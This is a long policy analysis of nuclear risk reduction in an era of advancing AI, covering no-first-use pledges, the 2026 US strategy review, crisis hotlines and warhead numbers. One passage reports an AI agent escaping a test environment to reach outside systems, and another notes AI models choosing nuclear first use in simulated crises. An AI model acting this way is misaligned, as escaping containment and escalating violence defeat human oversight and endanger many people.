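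The Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first in June 1982, in a message from Leonid Brezhnev to the United Nations. NATO governments dismissed the pledge. The Soviet Union and its allies had more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO did, so they gave up little by making it. NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to make up the difference, and a matching pledge would have removed that threat. East German files that became available after 1990 describe exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in a war.

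Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in November 1993, when its army was in a dire state. Its current doctrine allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. It also allows one after an attack on important sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation, even if the attack is non-nuclear.

The United States has never promised no first use, though it has come close to adopting sole purpose. In 2010 the Obama administration called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of US nuclear weapons and said it would work towards making that their only role. Barack Obama considered no first use in 2016 but dropped the idea after cabinet members and allies objected. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the US might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on nuclear forces, their command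 system and their warning sensors.

Joe Biden campaigned on sole purpose in 2020 but did not adopt it. His administration's 2022 posture review rejected both no-first-use and sole purpose because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage" to the United States and its allies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon’s Strategy Won’t Rule Out Nuclear Use Against Non-Nuclear Threats*. The administration kept sole purpose as a goal, but this reason for delaying it will probably grow stronger as AI improves conventional weapons and hacking.

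### The argument for a pledge

The case for no first use has four steps.

1. In a crisis, a government that expects a nuclear first strike has a reason to fire before it arrives.
2. A pledge that the government believes makes it expect a first strike less.
3. Using nuclear weapons first gains nothing against a state that can retaliate, since the retaliation would cost more than the gains are worth.
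4. A state that makes the pledge therefore gives up an option it would be foolish to use, and its rival has less reason to hurry.

A simple calculation shows when the first two steps matter. Suppose a government rates the harm from being struck first at 100, and the harm from striking first at only 80, because its strike would destroy some of the weapons its rival would otherwise use. Waiting does no harm if no attack comes. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, the expected harm is 100*p* from waiting and 80 from striking first. Striking first looks better only if *p* is above 80 percent.

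If the same government could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, it might lose only 30 by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 30 percent. If the rival then made a pledge that lowered *p* from 40 percent to 20, the pledge would prevent a war. With the older weapons, the same pledge would change nothing, because the government would have waited anyway. A pledge therefore helps most when a first strike would work well, but that is also when frightened leaders are least likely to believe it.

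Leaders do not really decide this way, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of *p*. The calculation also leaves out a domestic benefit. A government that has ruled out first use can remove first-use options from its war plans, which makes it harder for a reckless leader to order a nuclear strike first.

The third step is convincing when the alternative to using nuclear weapons is a defeat that the country would survive. It is weaker for a dictator who expects to die if his country loses the war. It also assumes that retaliation would follow, but a leader who is losing a war might take the enormous gamble that one small nuclear weapon used against ships at sea would frighten the other side into stopping.

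### Cheap words and anxious allies

The simplest objection is that a pledge is easy to make and nobody can verify it. Inspectors who count warheads have no way to check what a president would decide in a future war. A government can break the pledge in the time it takes to send a launch order. The Soviet pledge supports this objection, since NATO did not believe it and later evidence suggests that NATO was right.

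The United States has promised to defend NATO members, Japan, South Korea and others, and it relies partly on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to deter conventional invasions of them. Austin Long, who studies nuclear strategy, said at a Cato Institute event that extending deterrence to allies underpins US efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An ally that lost confidence in US protection after a no-first-use declaration might build its own bomb, and polls in South Korea regularly find that most people want their country to have one.

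These two objections are in tension, because a pledge that is only words should give allies little reason for alarm, but they can both be right about how people react. Rivals and allies each prepare for the worst. A Chinese planner would assume that the United States might break the pledge, while a Japanese planner would assume that it might keep it. The pledge could therefore reduce Japan's confidence in the United States without increasing China's.

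How much allies would lose from a pledge depends on where they are. A US nuclear strike to stop a conventional invasion would put American cities at risk, so allies already have reason to doubt that a president would order it. South Korea also has much stronger conventional forces than North Korea. The Baltic states are in a harder position, and so is Taiwan, which has no formal US guarantee. A US government that wanted to make a pledge would be wise to strengthen conventional defences there first and consult its allies early, which would take years.

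### What would make a pledge believable

A no-first-use pledge becomes believable when a state makes itself less able to strike first. For decades, outsiders could see physical evidence for China's pledge, because China had few missiles, kept most warheads in storage, and had no satellites to warn of an attack, so a first strike against the United States would have been suicidal. A larger force with warheads on its missiles removes much of that evidence, though it does not break the pledge.

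Forces designed for battlefield use create the most doubt about such declarations. A state could refuse to buy short-range nuclear weapons, or keep them in central storage far from the front. Neither step would prove much alone, because short-range weapons can also be used to retaliate, and a state without them could still strike first with long-range missiles. Central storage also makes warheads easier to destroy, as de-alerting does. Submarines help by letting a state wait before launching, though a rival cannot be sure that the state will wait.

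War plans are better evidence of a no-first-use policy than declarations, but they are harder to show to other countries. The United States could remove first-use options from the choices its officers prepare for the president. Congress could forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war, as Senator Edward Markey has proposed in several bills. A law would be harder to reverse than a speech and would give officers grounds to refuse an order that violated it. Military staff would also have to apply the policy to any planning software they use, since AI models have sometimes chosen to use nuclear weapons first in simulated crises.

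Rivals can judge a no-first-use pledge partly by watching military exercises. If nuclear units spend years practising launches only after a simulated nuclear attack, intelligence analysts have some evidence that the pledge shapes how officers think. If the units practise striking first, as Warsaw Pact forces did, the pledge looks like propaganda. AI could make this evidence more useful by comparing decades of radio traffic, satellite images and troop movements with the government's statements. It could also help a government stage misleading exercises, so a consistent record over many years should count for more than one impressive demonstration.

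A government can announce a no-first-use or sole-purpose pledge in an afternoon, but a suspicious rival has little reason to believe it until the government has acted consistently with it for years.

### The 2026 US nuclear strategy review

The United States is moving away from either declaration. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced that Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, and US Strategic Command would review nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes Robert Kadlec, a senior official for nuclear deterrence, saying that the review would examine the "two-peer problem", the need to deter Russia and China together.

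On 5 August in Omaha, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, described the likely results. Colby wants more limited options for regional wars. According to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026), he argued that the consequences of a massive strike would far outweigh the stakes of most regional wars, so a president would probably refuse to order one. An enemy who expects that refusal might use a small nuclear weapon, assuming that the United States would back down.

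Correll also argued to reporters that day that having more kinds of launchers in a region would make an enemy less sure of what it faced, and so less willing to use nuclear weapons there. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Correll describes a range of responses, from highly sophisticated non-kinetic capabilities (those that work without physical force, such as hacking) through conventional weapons to limited and then large nuclear strikes.

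Much of this argument is about responding to an enemy's nuclear use, which a no-first-use policy would still allow. The United States could buy every weapon Colby wants and still promise never to use them first. But both officials said US policy on when to use nuclear weapons would stay the same. That policy leaves first use possible in extreme circumstances, including after some non-nuclear attacks.

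Colby's earlier writing suggests that this is more than a formality. In 2014 he predicted that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons "to compensate for outright inferiority" in a war with China, according to an August 2026 Arms Control Association newsletter by Xiaodon Liang and Libby Flatoff. In 2022 he and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry.

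The United States already has some weapons suited to limited strikes, including the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. The Navy plans to field a nuclear cruise missile by 2032, and a Senate committee has recommended new air-launched and ground-launched weapons.

Low-yield weapons do not remove the danger of a misunderstanding. Colby warned in Omaha that leaders in a regional war might have very little time and could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack, according to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. This danger is a good reason to fear the W76-2 in particular, because a radar operator who sees a missile rise from a US submarine cannot tell whether it carries one small warhead or several large ones.

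NBC News reported on the day of the Omaha speeches that the review would also give damage limitation a lower priority. Colby did not confirm this directly, but he said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The United States has traditionally refused to accept that it and China are each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Liang thinks Colby came close to accepting that vulnerability.

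Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the choice to favour regional weapons suggests the United States will not, for now, try to keep damage-limitation capabilities ahead of both Russia and China. But he thinks the United States has postponed that problem and will keep such capabilities against each country. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes the possible change, because a rival that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them sooner. It strongly opposes the new tactical weapons because nobody can guarantee that a small nuclear war will stay small.

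Supporters of a larger US arsenal object to the plan for a different reason. They think a limited nuclear threat is believable only if the United States would also win any larger exchange, so that an enemy has nothing to gain by escalating. Colby's plan would depend on China backing down after a limited US strike, even though it could respond in kind or escalate. China might back down if it cared less about the outcome than the United States did, but that seems unlikely in a war over Taiwan.

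The lower priority for damage limitation could reassure China more than a pledge would. China fears losing its ability to retaliate, and a pledge that leaves US counterforce plans unchanged does little to address that fear. But Colby has said that the Pentagon will not publish the review, and Chinese planners have no reason to change their own plans in response to US changes that are kept secret.

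By early December, the Pentagon had not announced that the review was finished. Officials will use the completed review to update the president's guidance for nuclear war plans. Liang notes that the law requires them to send Congress a summary 60 days before the changes take effect. However, this requirement applies after a formal Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon chose not to conduct. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that the House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the requirement to any "similar" evaluation, which would close a possible loophole.

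Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 November asking him to cancel the plans immediately. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable". According to the Greek aviation magazine Ptisi, the senators asked for a classified briefing and for written answers by 15 December, including any studies showing that escalation can be controlled.

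### Attacking nuclear forces without nuclear weapons

AI could make a no-first-use pledge much less reassuring even if no one breaks it. No-first-use and sole-purpose declarations cover only nuclear weapons, so a state that has made one might still use AI to find a rival's mobile missile launchers and destroy them with conventional missiles or drones. It could also hack the rival's command system. Liang and Flatoff's definition of damage limitation includes disabling enemy forces by non-kinetic means, so the idea is already familiar to US planners.

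Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 was a partial test of whether a country would respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces. Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to strike several air bases, one of them in Siberia. US officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and completed their missions with the help of AI. Russia's doctrine arguably allowed a nuclear response, since the bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use any.

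Russia's restraint after losing part of its nuclear force to conventional weapons is mildly encouraging. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and it faced no threat of a disarming strike. A government that had just lost half of its submarines would have much more reason to act before it lost the rest.

The same thing could happen by accident in a war between the United States and China. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. US forces would have strong reasons to destroy the conventionally armed missiles, which can hit ships and air bases. Software that finds the missiles' launch trucks may not be able to identify which type of warhead each one carries. The United States could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force without intending to, and Chinese leaders might not believe it was an accident.

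A government that finds malware in its nuclear command system may not know whether a rival put it there to spy or to block a launch order. If the government's pledge has an exception for attacks on nuclear forces, it has to decide whether the malware counts as such an attack. The exception makes the pledge more believable, since few people expect a state to do nothing while it loses its deterrent, but it also creates another way for a hacker or a software fault to start a nuclear war.

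It might be better for rivals to also pledge not to attack each other's nuclear forces or command systems by any means. India and Pakistan have had a related agreement since the early 1990s. They promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January, a practice they have kept up through several crises. The lists cover places such as reactors and fuel plants, which are much easier to leave alone in a war than missile trucks.

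A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems would be more practical than one about missiles, because every nuclear power wants its rivals to stay in control of their own weapons, at least until a war begins. The pledge would be almost impossible to verify, and states that want the option of a disarming strike would be reluctant to make it. It could still be useful in peacetime if it led governments to require a senior official's approval before their hackers entered such a system.

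### Who can afford a pledge?

States tend to keep the threat of first use when they expect to lose a conventional war. NATO did so when the Soviet Union had more tanks, Russia returned to the threat after the Soviet collapse, and Pakistan maintains it against India. A 2022 North Korean law goes further and calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. China is a partial exception. It pledged no first use in 1964 although it was far behind technologically, but it had a huge army and territory, and almost no nuclear weapons to use first.

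If AI gives one side much better conventional forces, its rivals will probably rely more on nuclear threats. They may station short-range nuclear weapons near the front, let local commanders use them, or name more kinds of attack that could bring a nuclear response. China might keep its no-first-use pledge in public while adding an exception for attacks on its nuclear forces. China has long defended the pledge's current wording, so a change to it would be a useful warning sign.

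The state that is ahead in AI can make a pledge more easily, because it does not need nuclear weapons to win a conventional war and benefits if everyone else agrees not to use them first. For the same reason, its rivals will see little generosity in the offer. They may suspect, as NATO did of the Soviet pledge in 1982, that the stronger side is trying to remove the one threat that protects them.

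Even if the United States leads in AI research, it may not feel ahead militarily, because a country with the best models can still run out of missiles or ships. Colby's proposals rest on the fear that the United States could lose a regional war close to China.

### What a pledge is worth on each course

If AI progress is slow, a US no-first-use pledge would bring a small benefit. Submarines would still protect each side's ability to retaliate, so neither would have much reason to fear a disarming strike. The main drawback would be harm to relations with allies, which the United States could reduce by building up conventional forces first. Allies would accept a sole-purpose declaration more easily, but rivals could rely on it less because it is more ambiguous. China and India already have no-first-use pledges and would give up little by keeping them in this case.

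AI that was powerful but not decisive would make fear of a first strike more common, so a credible pledge would be more valuable. A strict pledge would also be harder to keep, because conventional weapons and hackers could threaten nuclear forces. The most useful pledge would combine no first use with restraint in attacking nuclear command systems and visible changes to plans and exercises. Governments would have to start before this fear became common, because a pledge made during a crisis would have no record of compliance to support it. Weaker states would probably refuse to join or insist on an exception for attacks on their nuclear forces.

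With decisive AI, the leading state would give up little by making a pledge, and the pledge would reassure almost nobody. The state could still disarm its rivals with conventional weapons, or coerce them by showing that it could, without breaking the pledge. A state that has fallen behind would be unwise to make a strict pledge, because threatening to use nuclear weapons while it still has them may be one of its last ways to resist coercion. That threat would also be extremely dangerous, since it depends on convincing the stronger side that a desperate government will act before it loses its weapons.

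## Crisis hotlines

Hotlines are for communicating during a crisis, whereas governments make pledges about nuclear use years before anyone tests them. In a crisis, a leader may need to explain within minutes why bombers have taken off, or to ask whether a rival meant to fire the missile that has just crossed the border. Hotlines are cheap, and the five recognised nuclear powers prefer them to most other measures. Their record is mixed, mostly because a hotline is useful only if the other side wants to talk.

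### What a hotline consists of

A hotline needs a communications link, staff, a way to verify who sent a message, and someone at the other end who is authorized and willing to answer.

The oldest crisis hotline links Washington and Moscow. It began as a pair of teletype machines, which print typed messages, and was never a red telephone. It used text because text is easier to translate accurately than speech and gives a leader time to think. The cable ran through Finland, where a farmer once cut it with a plough, so the two governments kept a radio circuit as a backup. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), a history for the Stanley Center, a US peace foundation, lists the later upgrades: a satellite link in 1978, fax by 1986 and email in 2008.

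Operators at each end sent test messages every hour, and the Americans often chose passages from literature. To authenticate messages, each government delivered reels of random code through its embassy in the other's capital. Only someone with the matching reel could write or read a message, a much safer check than recognising a voice.

Better technology cannot make a government willing to answer a hotline. After a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. Silence does not always mean hostility, since Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the party leadership has agreed on a position.

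### Leaders, commanders and notification centres

Leader-to-leader lines are for rare emergencies that only a president can stop. Military lines let officers handle smaller problems, such as two air forces flying over the same town, before they reach a president. Officers cannot settle a political dispute, but they can often keep a near miss from starting one. Miller cites press reports that US and Russian officers sometimes used their line over Syria ten or twelve times a day.

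The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, staffed around the clock, to exchange routine notices. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area, so a radar crew that sees the missile can match it to the notice.

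In November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned the United States 30 minutes earlier through its nuclear risk reduction centre, although the 1988 launch notification agreement did not cover missiles of that range. The system worked even though relations between the two countries were very poor.

Launch notices also have to reach the people monitoring the radar. Norway told Russia about its 1995 research rocket weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew, a problem that a better hotline would not have fixed.

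### Did the line change the outcome?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had no direct line. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving coded cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. A letter from Nikita Khrushchev proposing a way to end the crisis took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy, and Moscow radio broadcast a harsher letter the next morning. According to a booklet by the National Communications System, a US agency that Kennedy created in response to the crisis, the breakdown in communications dangerously prolonged it.

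But the confusion also helped Kennedy, who publicly answered the first letter and ignored the second. If he could have asked Khrushchev which one counted, Khrushchev might have said the second. The settlement depended on a private meeting at which Kennedy's brother Robert told Dobrynin that US missiles would leave Turkey. A hotline could have saved hours in which an accident might have started a war, but Kennedy would still have had to make that concession.

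The United States proposed a hotline in December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, less than nine months after the proposal.

The US-Soviet hotline had its first big test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, a US spy ship, in what Israel called a mistake. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that the US aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. This is the best example of the line working as its designers intended, because the Soviet Union might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

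Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. As Miller says, the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. The crisis ended partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

In the October 1973 war, Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The most dangerous message came the next night, when he warned through Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, not the hotline, that Soviet forces might go to Egypt alone. Before replying, US officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide and relied on Soviet intelligence to notice. Egypt then dropped its request for superpower troops. The two governments used the hotline for part of their argument, but it probably did not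 change how the crisis ended.

On 4 February 2023, just after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with China's defence minister. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The refusal did little harm because neither side was close to fighting, but refusing a call during a clash over Taiwan could be disastrous. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that China also refused a planned meeting between ministers in November 2024.

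When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, they had a working hotline between their directors general of military operations. The Indian director general said that he used it on 7 May to try to explain India's first strikes, but that Pakistan rebuffed him and promised a severe response. On the afternoon of 10 May, his Pakistani counterpart called, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

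US officials had been telephoning both governments, and India and the United States still disagree about how much those calls mattered. Either way, the generals were mostly carrying out a decision their governments had already made. The hotline helped in practical ways, since the two sides in a ceasefire need to set an exact time and have someone to call when a unit keeps shooting.

A more worrying case came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan complained that India had not used the military line to warn it, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Explaining an accident is the easiest use of a hotline, but the two governments failed at it despite plenty of practice with hotlines.

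### Which channels work in late 2026

| Pair | Political leaders | Militaries | Launch notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Secure line, apparently little used | High-level contacts, which both agreed to restore in February 2026 | Yes, under the 1988 agreement |
| United States and China | Line agreed in 1998 | Regular talks and a telephone link | No standing agreement |
| India and Pakistan | Foreign ministry line, reportedly dormant | Line between operations directors | Ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missiles |

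New START required each side to notify the other when it moved, converted or destroyed a missile or launcher, which let planners keep track of the other's force. Russia stopped sending these notices in 2023, and the obligation to send them ended when the treaty expired. A separate 1988 agreement on launch notices did not expire with the treaty. Russian officials promised in 2023 to keep following it, so launch notices have probably continued. A 1989 agreement on notice of major nuclear exercises and a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea also remain.

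The leaders' hotline between Washington and Moscow still exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that nobody was using it. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin prefer to telephone or meet. That is fine for ordinary diplomacy, but it leaves them with little practice using the system they would need if ordinary lines failed.

Contacts between the United States and China have improved in 2026. China.com, a Chinese news site, reported in September that the commander of China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, had held bilateral talks for the first time with the head of US forces in the Pacific. Later that month the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

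The talks have continued since then. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials met on 2 and 3 November and discussed extra channels and faster ways to communicate. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met two weeks later in Shanghai to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

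But by early December neither government had announced signing the memorandum. The Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, blamed the slow progress on disagreements inside the US administration. China has cut off military talks over Taiwan several times, most thoroughly in August 2022, so a year of good meetings is weak evidence that anyone would answer a call during a conflict.

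### CATALINK

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, many of which have no direct line. Allies such as Britain and France hardly need one, but North Korea and the United States do. Three states drawn into the same war might also need a shared line, because every existing nuclear hotline connects only two sides.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a proposed backup to existing hotlines, for emergencies in which other systems have failed. A leader would type a message on the Puck, a simple device that does nothing else. The Broker, an interface inside the system, would route it. If ordinary networks were down, the message could pass from relay to relay across a radio mesh that uses several frequencies. The designers expect delivery within minutes.

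The design deals well with distrust between states. The software is short and public, so each state's engineers can inspect every line. Each state would build its own devices using suppliers it trusts, so none would have to rely on a device made by a rival. The designers also plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended.

CATALINK might be most valuable after a nuclear war starts. Miller quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that an unwanted war would be extremely hard to stop without some way to communicate. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the existing hotline might fail in all but the most limited nuclear exchanges. Nobody can be sure that a radio mesh would do better, but more routes would help.

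CATALINK is a promising design, but seven years after the workshop that produced the idea, it still needs users. Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, back the project with money and diplomacy. According to the brief, however, most nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them, would have to support it. The European Leadership Network and the institute have called the project ready for those states to evaluate, yet the institute still lists technical development among its next steps.

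### Channels for AI incidents

The September agreement between the United States and China also included a separate channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the November summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

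Such a channel could matter if an AI agent broke into another country's military systems. Gryazin's European Leadership Network commentary mentions a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. That breach did not involve a nuclear network. But if a US company's agent broke into a Chinese early-warning computer, Chinese officers would want to know at once whether the US military had sent it, and US officials might know nothing about it until the company told them. To be useful, the channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report such breaches to the government within hours.

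A hotline message that blames an intrusion on an AI agent's mistake may be hard to believe, because a government would say the same thing if its hackers had been caught planting malware. The explanation would be more convincing if the sender handed over technical logs and helped to remove the agent, but either step could reveal secrets.

Gryazin recommends adding AI incidents and cyberattacks to existing crisis procedures, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and testing hotlines regularly. Regular testing is the cheapest of these measures. Hourly test messages prove that the link works, but not that the defence minister can be reached at night, so governments should sometimes hold unannounced drills that end only when a named official has answered. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues more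 broadly that the two governments should start talking before they need to.

### Forged messages and fast crises

Impostors were a problem before AI. In November 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Voice-cloning software makes such hoaxes much easier, which is a good reason to use encrypted text rather than rely on personal phone numbers, like the one Trump said he had given Kim Jong Un in 2018.

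An attacker would have to steal the codes or take over a terminal to fake a message on a well-built hotline. Blocking the line may be easier. If an attacker cut the link to Beijing during a crisis, US officials might assume that China was again refusing to answer. Backup routes and automatic delivery receipts would let them tell whether the line had failed or China was choosing not to reply.

Speed is a harder problem. Suppose each side needs four minutes to write a message and three to send and translate it, and the side receiving a question needs five minutes to find the answer. The question would take seven minutes and the reply 12, for a total of 19. A US president would first hear of a Russian ICBM attack about ten minutes after it began and would have to launch silo missiles by about minute 25. If the president's side started writing a question at minute ten, the answer would arrive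 at about minute 29, after that deadline.

If AI translation saved two minutes in each direction, the answer would arrive just as time ran out. Messages that both sides had drafted in advance, such as a notice of an accidental launch, would save a few more minutes. Neither measure would help against a missile from a nearby submarine. A president willing to ride out an attack has much more time, so giving up launch under attack makes a hotline more useful.

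Hotlines are more useful in the hours or days before anyone fires than afterward, but AI could shorten that period if drones and hacking tools act faster than officials can follow. Governments would then have to rely more on advance notices. AI can translate messages and check that they are genuine, but it cannot make leaders willing to compromise.

### Lying and stalling

Governments have used trusted channels to deceive. Before the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried private messages to the Kennedys, assured them that the Soviet Union was not putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Bolshakov may not have known this was false. A government planning an attack could use a hotline to claim that its missiles were part of an exercise, or to ask for 20 minutes to investigate.

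A government is safer if it checks every hotline message against satellites and radar, and never delays moving submarines or missile trucks out of danger because of one. In ordinary crises, governments have a reason not to lie, because if they are caught they will not be believed next time. But an attacker that expects to disarm its rival does not need to be believed again. A state whose weapons can survive an attack loses little by listening, while one that must fire within minutes could lose a great deal.

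Chinese officials have a different objection. They compare crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver, arguing that the lines encourage US forces to take more risks near China. They may be partly right, but crisis lines also protect China, which has a great deal to lose in a clash.

### Hotlines under slow, powerful and decisive AI

If AI progress is slow, better hotlines are worth having because they cost little and governments can set them up within months. They mainly help by preventing a conventional war from escalating, but this benefit is modest because leaders have often ignored their hotlines or used them to make threats. An agreement between the United States and China to notify each other of missile launches would probably do more good than another hotline.

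If AI is powerful but not decisive, hotlines become more valuable. Leaders would face more fakes, unexplained malware and accidents involving software that nobody fully controls, so they would have more reason to ask a rival what was going on. The best investments would be encrypted text, advance notices and unannounced drills. Governments should make them early, because officials who have never spoken to each other are unlikely to start during a fast-moving crisis.

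Under decisive AI, a hotline would not stop a leading state that had decided to attack or coerce its rival, and the weaker state would have good reason to suspect that any reassuring message was meant to stall. A hotline could still prevent a panicked launch if the leading state had no plan to attack and backed its assurances with visible restraint, such as keeping its bombers on the ground. It would also give a state facing an ultimatum a way to negotiate terms before its leaders concluded that they had to use their weapons or lose them.

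## Cutting the number of warheads

Unlike hotlines and pledges, which can only help to prevent a nuclear war, cutting warheads could also reduce the deaths and climate damage if one happened. Supporters also want cuts in peacetime because a state facing fewer enemy weapons is under less pressure to build its own.

The main objection to cutting warheads is that a small force is easier to destroy in a first strike than a large one. This objection gets stronger as detection improves, so the case for cuts depends heavily on how much AI helps a country find its opponent's weapons.

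### Arsenals in 2026

Nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). About 2,400 of these are retired and waiting to be dismantled. The table shows the rest, counting warheads as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational bombers.

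| Country | Deployed | Stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. In *World nuclear forces*, written for SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025. Part of that rise comes from a new estimate of Russia's arsenal rather than new weapons.

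### Deployments since New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 launchers. The American and Russian figures in the table are higher mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were stored at its base.

No public evidence shows that either country has gone far past the treaty's limits since it expired in February. Russian officials said that month that they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Putin's original offer was for one year, so it runs out in February 2027. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the treaty's end that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That report may have been premature. The Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each submarine to comply with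 the treaty, and the $62 million Congress provided to reopen them was for work after 1 March, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The federation expected the work to take several months, if not years.

Both countries could expand quickly without building a single new warhead, by taking some out of storage.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
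|---|---|---|---|
| Silo and mobile missiles | About 400 more | About 400 more | Probably years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more | 200 to 300 more | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds available | Days or weeks |

The US Air Force has said it is ready to put several warheads on each silo-based missile if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. But Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly get ahead in a race to add warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports.

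Neither side now sends the other any data, so outside estimates will get worse every year, and military planners tend to assume the worst when they lack information. An informal promise to stay near 1,550 deployed warheads would be worth having even without inspections. Satellites could detect submarines returning to port one after another to load more warheads, though they could not count the warheads inside a missile.

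### Soot and famine

Nuclear explosions over cities start huge fires that produce soot. If the soot rises above the level where rain forms, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effects of a range of nuclear wars on the climate, crops and fisheries. The table shows four of their cases. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, Russia fights the United States and its allies.

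| Weapons used | Size of each | Soot, in million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
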